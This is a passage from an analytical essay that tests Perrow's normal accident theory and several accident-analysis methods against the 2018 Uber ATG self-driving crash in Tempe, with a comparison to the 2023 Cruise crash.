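### Which interactions were unexpected?

Perrow's definition leaves some doubt about how strict the test should be. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, uses the criterion of whether the system's designers anticipated the interaction. Perrow's encyclopedia entry describes interactions that designers "could not" have anticipated. If failing to anticipate the interaction were enough, a careless company could turn an ordinary accident into a system accident by not thinking ahead. The table therefore separates whether the designers anticipated the interaction from whether they could have. It also covers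 whether anyone could have seen the interaction in time to act.

| Interaction | Did Uber ATG anticipate it? | Could it have? | Was it visible in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels erased the history needed to predict a crossing | No public record that it did | Probably, with suitable tests | Not to the operator |
| A late emergency met rules that withheld hard braking | Yes, the rules covered this case | Yes | Not in the car, but the rule was known to its designers |
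| The braking rules relied on an operator who might look away | Partly, through training and the phone ban | Yes, it had caught 18 operators using phones | Yes, on video from earlier shifts |
| Reliable software reduced the operator's attention | Not adequately, according to the NTSB | Yes, from published research | Probably, on video over several months |
| Volvo's AEB could conflict with the ADS | Yes, so it switched the AEB off | Yes | Yes, before the tests |
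| Removing the second operator reduced the reports that led to video checks | No public record that it did | Yes, from its own procedures | Yes, over about five months |

The interaction between the changing labels and the missing tracking history is the part of the crash that best fits Perrow's account of a system accident. Neither problem would have been obvious to the driver, and there is no sign that the engineers knew how dangerous the combination could be.

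Uber's engineers probably could have found the problem, though. According to the NTSB, Uber ATG regularly reviewed segments of video from the cars' eleven cameras as part of its development work. Comparing footage of people crossing the road with the software's labels and predictions for them might have exposed the problem. The engineers would have needed to pick the right footage, and probably little of it showed a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. But they could have asked what the software would predict for any moving object whose label kept changing, without having to imagine this exact scene.

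The braking rules fit Perrow's definition poorly. Uber ATG had decided in advance what the car would do if it recognized a danger too late to avoid a crash within its braking limits, and it relied mainly on the operator for protection in that case. The car followed this plan. The designers had therefore anticipated emergencies in which the car would not brake hard, even if they expected the operator to intervene.

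Each of the two main braking rules was also dangerous on its own, because either would have prevented effective braking. In Perrow's typical system accident, by contrast, small failures that people could handle separately become dangerous together.

Vasquez's position also differed from that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who were looking at their instruments and could not tell what was happening inside the reactor. The interaction was hidden from Vasquez too, but she did not need to understand the software to see a person in the road.

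The absence of a logged fault is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Perrow counts design, procedures and operators as components, and all three failed in Tempe. The design failure was a rule that treated an unknown moving object as stationary. Uber ATG had planned, or could have recognized, most of the links between these failures.

Perrow's treatment of other disasters also suggests that the crash was not a system accident. He did not consider the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill to be true system accidents, because people had made large and clearly avoidable mistakes. In the purest kind of system accident, he wrote, "no one did anything seriously wrong". That is hard to say of Uber, which left one operator, whom it rarely checked, to supervise an unfinished car for hours.

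Perrow's explanation of why preventable accidents still happen fits Tempe better than his account of system accidents. He lists production pressure, investigations that blame the operator first, and risk shifted onto the public. Former employees described production pressure at Uber ATG, although parts of their accounts are contested. The NTSB investigated the company thoroughly but still put the operator first in its probable cause. Herzberg bore the risk of the tests although she had no part in them.

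### "Predictable and avoidable"

In his concurring statement, Vice Chairman Landsberg rejected the word "accident". He reserved it for events that nobody could foresee and called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". He noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen between intersections. Uber ATG already knew about the hazard, since it trained operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks.

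Landsberg and Perrow use different terms, which makes their disagreement look larger than it is. Perrow also thought that accidents in certain systems were predictable in general, though not in their details. In February 2018, someone who knew nothing about tracking histories could have predicted that a test car would eventually fail to react to a pedestrian while its operator was looking away.

That general prediction was enough to justify better safeguards. A second operator who watched the road or a camera that detected distraction could have helped whatever caused the software's mistake, so Uber ATG did not have to anticipate the one interaction that comes closest to Perrow's definition.

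Landsberg did accept that finding such mistakes in advance is hard. He wrote that bugs "can be extremely difficult to eliminate when buried deeply in a system", and that aviation automation is "child's play" compared with automating road vehicles. This part of his statement supports Perrow, because no company can expect to find every harmful interaction in millions of lines of code before testing a car.

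Uber ATG's later fixes, most of them in place within nine months, are mixed evidence on whether the crash fits Perrow's account. An easy repair does not prove that the problem was easy to foresee. Perrow quotes a chemical plant engineer who wrote that an accident there would not have happened if the staff had known beforehand what they knew afterward. Uber ATG may likewise have been unable to foresee the problem with the tracking histories.

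But restoring the second operator required no new knowledge, because Uber ATG had used two people per car until the previous autumn. The changes also directly addressed the causes of the crash. After American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, a case that Perrow's entry cites, hundreds of remedial steps followed, but they were largely irrelevant. An accident that arises from an obscure combination of small mistakes is harder to prevent by correcting any one of them.

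### How useful is the theory?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, would probably not be surprised that the Tempe crash fits Perrow's theory poorly. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly, is wrong in some crucial respects and is of very limited use for policy. He also thinks that attempts to expand it with ideas about power and interest groups replace the theory instead of improving it.

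Perrow accepted that system accidents are rare but argued, in effect, that rarity is little comfort when a single accident can kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas. He proposed abandoning such systems, scaling them back or redesigning them. His argument is weaker for self-driving cars, since one crash usually kills few people. All the Volvos in Uber ATG's 2017 fleet ran the same software, so a design mistake could cause many crashes, but probably not all at once.

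The complaint that Perrow's concepts are vague is stronger in the Tempe case. Coupling looks extremely tight if we measure from when the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, but looser if we measure from the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car still had time to slow gently. Coupling also depends on speed, since a car covers 350 feet in about 5.3 seconds at 45 mph and about 9.5 seconds at 25 mph, the limit Uber ATG adopted when it resumed testing. Both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, resulted partly from choices the company could change.

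Researchers can measure complexity and coupling more carefully. Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker (1999), who applied the two concepts to the petroleum industry and, he says, found support for the theory. Their work is evidence that the concepts can be measured, but it does not provide a scale for test cars.

The boundaries of the system are also unclear. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that whether an event counts as a normal accident can depend on how the analyst defines the system. If the system in Tempe was only the prediction software, the crash involved an unexpected interaction between labels, histories and goals. If the system was the whole test program, the software's mistakes were an expected component failure that the remaining safeguards should have handled.

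The wider definition makes more sense here. Uber ATG never intended the unfinished software to drive without a person ready to take over, so the safety of the test depended on both. But this choice of boundary makes the answer partly a matter of judgment. According to the article, no period without accidents can refute Perrow's theory, because one may still happen later. By the same reasoning, the 50,000 earlier trips in Tempe do not count against the theory, and one crash does little to confirm it.

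Hopkins offers an alternative and is more optimistic about prevention. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on his study of an accident at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, describes the "safety case" approach, which requires a company to identify its hazards systematically and plan how to prevent or respond to them. The EU, Australia and the UK have been adopting it for several high-risk industries.

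Anyone writing a safety case for the Tempe tests could have asked what would happen if the software missed a pedestrian while the operator was looking down. Even without finding the problem with tracking histories, they could have concluded that the car would probably hit the pedestrian.

Perrow's entry cites the sociologist Lee Clarke, who found that organizations justify risky activities with "fantasy documents" based on unrealistic assumptions. A safety case that assumed the operator would always be attentive would have been such a document. A safety case would have helped only if someone independent had checked that assumption.

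### Does the Cruise crash fit better?

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a useful comparison because its sequence of events was much stranger. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The taxi's software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

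As in Tempe, the software lost track of a person, and a safety measure then contributed to the harm. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, since a stopped car can cause another collision, but here it became dangerous because the software had misunderstood the first impact. That sequence is closer to Perrow's idea of failures that interact unexpectedly than Tempe's braking rule, which did nearly what its designers intended.

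The answers to the same three questions are less clear for this crash than for Tempe. Cruise does not seem to have anticipated this combination of a person thrown from another car, a misread collision and an automatic maneuver. It might have anticipated the more general danger, because people sometimes end up under cars, and a human driver who has just hit someone would normally check before moving. The taxi was empty, so no operator on board could see the danger and stop the car.

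Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated in the recall notice that, before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a rare event is easier to miss in testing than a pedestrian crossing between intersections, which Uber ATG's operators encountered routinely.

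The Cruise crash fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity better than the Tempe crash does, but its coupling was looser at the decisive moment. In Tempe, the car was approaching Herzberg at more than 40 mph when the software recognized the danger. The Cruise taxi had already stopped, and it could have stayed there until someone checked underneath.

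## Do other methods of accident analysis find different causes?

Reason's and Perrow's theories focus on different parts of the Tempe crash. Other researchers have analyzed the crash with other methods. One team applied eight of these to the same evidence, so we can see how much the choice of method affects the result.

### Eight methods, one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared methods of accident analysis to find one that British road investigators could use. About 1,700 people die on UK roads each year, but the country had no national body to investigate road crashes, as it did for aviation, shipping and rail accidents. Stanton (2019), a human factors engineer at the University of Southampton, had first made the comparison in a report of the same title for the RAC Foundation, a transport research charity.

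The team had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories to work from, because the final report was not yet out.

The team ultimately recommended AcciMap, a method the engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997. The analyst charts decisions, actions and events at every level, from equipment up to government, and draws arrows between those that influenced each other. For Tempe, the team identified 19 actors, including people and organizations, and 39 decisions, actions and events. The top of the chart shows the lack of international and national standards, which left Uber without technical guidance on testing. The team also drew up 21 possible recommendations, from new testing standards to putting phones in the glovebox before driving off.

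HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), which is based on Reason's model, sorts failures into four levels, from unsafe acts up to organizational influences. The team listed 12 failures, including "overtasking" the operator, who had to watch the road, the instruments, the car's behavior and Uber's display, take notes, and be ready to take over. The list does not include regulators because the standard version of HFACS has no level above the company.

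Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, developed STAMP-CAST. It treats an accident as a failure of control, so the analyst checks each level for unenforced limits, actions carried out badly by people or machines, and missing feedback. The team found failures at every level. For example, Volvo had let Uber's engineers disable its safety system, and Uber's training had not kept operators off their phones. The team concluded that the problems were mainly with control rather than feedback.

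The table summarizes the other five analyses.

| Method | What the analyst does | Result for Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | Works backward from the accident through combinations of causes | Herzberg's crossing, the inactive AEB and the operator's late reaction were all necessary |
| Bow-Tie | Lists threats and safeguards on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | Six threats, with no working safeguard against any of them |
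| STEP | Places each participant's actions on a timeline | A sequence from the car's departure at 9:14 p.m. to the operator's emergency call |
| EAST-BL | Maps networks of tasks, actors and information | Problems in 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 actors and 8 of 26 items of information |
| FRAM | Looks for normal variations in performance that cause harm in combination | 7 of 13 functions did not work as safe operation required |

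Of the eight methods, FRAM is the closest to Perrow's idea that small failures can become dangerous in combination. But the failures in Tempe were not all small, since the operator's monitoring and the car's emergency braking both failed.

### Why the team preferred AcciMap

Stanton and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of criteria:

- **Levels covered:** AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six levels of Rasmussen's framework, from equipment to government. EAST-BL covered five, Bow-Tie three and the rest four.
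- **Theory:** AcciMap could represent six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen. Most of the others managed five, and FRAM only three.
- **Quality of the method:** AcciMap and fault tree analysis did best on criteria such as reliability, validity and how easily someone else can check the work.
- **Practicality:** AcciMap did best on criteria such as ease of use, training and time.

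The first two comparisons favor AcciMap almost by design, since Rasmussen created both the method and the framework behind the criteria. Stanton and his co-authors acknowledge that its high score on the theoretical criteria is perhaps "no surprise". They also based the practical scores on their own expertise and experience of applying the methods to this crash. However, Stanton helped create EAST-BL, so the team did not simply choose its own method.

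AcciMap has no fixed list of categories, so it is flexible, but two analysts may draw quite different charts of the same crash. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues say that most of the eight methods have little or no evidence of reliability and validity. *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* (Read, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) later used a systems approach to compare automation-related accidents across different kinds of transport. Stanton and Salmon also co-wrote that study, so it is not an independent test of the method either.

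AcciMap could represent every principle except the gradual shift from safe to unsafe operation under pressure. This is a significant gap for Tempe, where Uber ATG removed safeguards one at a time. An AcciMap can include each decision, but it does not show the risk growing over time. The paper suggests adding diagrams of feedback loops to fill the gap.

The team also made factual mistakes, despite using eight methods. In several analyses, it wrote that Uber's software tried to activate Volvo's automatic emergency braking and failed because engineers had disabled it. The NTSB's final report later clarified that the two systems were separate. The team also described the road as unlit and suggested better lighting, although the road had streetlights.

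### Macrae's five kinds of risk

Macrae had much more material. He analyzed 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, 7 from Uber's safety reviews and company publications, and 23 press reports. He labeled the relevant facts in each document, grouped similar labels together, and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns, which he sorted into five kinds of risk.

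| Kind of risk | Where it comes from | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Connections that let a failure spread | Wrong labels delayed the prediction, and the braking rules then prevented a strong response |
| Organizational | Weak supervision, expertise or oversight | Uber ATG had no dedicated manager for operational safety |
| Technological | The design and limits of the technology | The software lost an object's history when its label changed |
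| Epistemic | Gaps in knowledge of how the system might fail | The cars reportedly produced more incidents than staff could review |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | People assumed that an operator could stay alert for hours |

Macrae bases the structural category mainly on Perrow and draws heavily on Reason for the organizational one. He treats all five categories as complementary ways of looking at the same crash. But he had theories like these in mind when he grouped the evidence, so finding both in his results does not independently support either one.

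The categories also overlap a great deal, so the 24 patterns are not 24 separate causes. Removing the second operator, for example, appears as an organizational problem because it weakened supervision, as an epistemic one because fewer people could notice odd behavior by the car, and as a cultural one because of the reported focus on mileage.

This overlap helps Macrae trace how one kind of risk led to another. For example, he connects the belief that people can stay alert with a test program that relied on them to do so.

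Macrae's epistemic category adds the most to the NTSB's account. Operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but this does not seem to have led Uber to make a focused effort to improve how the software handled them. Macrae also cites reports that frequent braking and swerving gave one operator a mild concussion in late 2017, and that some employees were discouraged from seeking data on safety problems. He concludes that a company should test only as much as it can learn from, and should run fewer cars if staff cannot keep up with the incidents. None of the NTSB's six recommendations sets such a limit.

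### A railway model and errors of judgment

Sajeev Appicharla, a systems engineer, has analyzed the crash twice using a model first developed in 2005 at Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board. His conference paper *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) makes 14 observations. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) published it in July 2026. *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025), written for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), draws nine lessons from the crash and applies them to automated trains.

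The model combines Reason's model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a detailed checklist of management failings. Its premise is that an accident requires a source of harm, someone exposed to it, and inadequate barriers between them. In Tempe, the source of harm was the moving car, the person exposed was Herzberg, and the inadequate barriers ranged from federal policy to the monitoring of operators. The analyst then uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's research on mental shortcuts to look for the errors of judgment behind those barriers.

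Appicharla concludes that the designers knew the software had weaknesses and relied on the operator to make up for them, but overlooked how poorly people do this job. Appicharla also concludes that Uber ATG failed to learn from earlier accidents, such as the 2016 crash in Williston.

It is much harder to show that a particular bias caused these decisions. Appicharla worked from published documents and did not interview the designers. A poor decision can also come from time pressure, ignorance or a deliberate compromise, and an analyst who looks for a bias behind every weak barrier will probably find one. One of the nine lessons is that engineers and human factors experts overestimate the risk that the operator will fail and underestimate the risk that the technology will. This may describe some explanations of the crash, but it doesn't fit Uber ATG's decisions well, because the company trusted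 its operators too much.

The INCOSE paper also concludes that the NTSB's recommendations do not address risks in the wider social and technical system. That seems wrong, because the NTSB sent five of the six to organizations outside Uber. The paper itself notes that the recommendations implicitly follow Rasmussen's framework.

Appicharla's most useful criticism is that the NTSB described how the software kept changing its label for Herzberg but did not investigate the machine learning behind those labels, or whether the training data had gaps. Neither paper provides evidence that the training data were at fault. But if the data included few people pushing bicycles, for example, better data might have helped the software label Herzberg consistently.

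### Where the results differ, and why

The table compares causes across the three sets of analyses.

| Cause | Stanton's eight methods | Macrae | Appicharla | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator not watching the road | All | Yes | Yes | – |
| Volvo's AEB switched off | All | Yes | Yes | – |
| Herzberg's crossing | All | As an event the car should have handled | Yes | Categories |
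| Weak rules for testing | AcciMap and STAMP-CAST | Yes | Yes | Categories |
| Lost tracking history | None | Yes | No | Evidence, and the analyst's focus |
| Rare checks of operator videos | None | Yes | As weak oversight | Evidence |
| Pressure to launch | As background | Yes | In general terms | Both |
| Designers' mental shortcuts | None | No | Yes | Categories |

The agreement on the first two causes is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be. All three analyses relied on the NTSB, and Appicharla also drew on Stanton and Macrae.

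The differences among Stanton's eight analyses are more informative, because the same team used the same evidence each time. Weak regulation appears only in the analyses whose method includes regulation. A company that relied on HFACS alone could therefore do a careful analysis and never ask whether the state should have required a safety plan.

Using categories can also lead an analyst to claim more than the evidence supports. HFACS classifies violations as routine or exceptional, and the team classified the operator's alleged viewing of a show as routine. But their evidence about her viewing covered only one trip, which cannot establish a habit.

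The analyses omitted the tracking history and video checks because the preliminary report did not describe either. Several of the methods could have included them. HFACS, for example, has a category for inadequate supervision. Using the final report would probably also have changed the STAMP-CAST result, because rare video checks and the lack of an alert during action suppression are both failures of feedback.

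However, Appicharla had the final report and still did not discuss the lost tracking history, so the available evidence does not fully determine what an analysis covers. A better test of the methods, which none of these studies ran, would have several analysts apply each one separately to the final report.

Most of these methods would not show which cause mattered most. On an AcciMap, for example, the lack of an international standard and the operator looking down would each get one box, although an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash and a standard might have made no difference.
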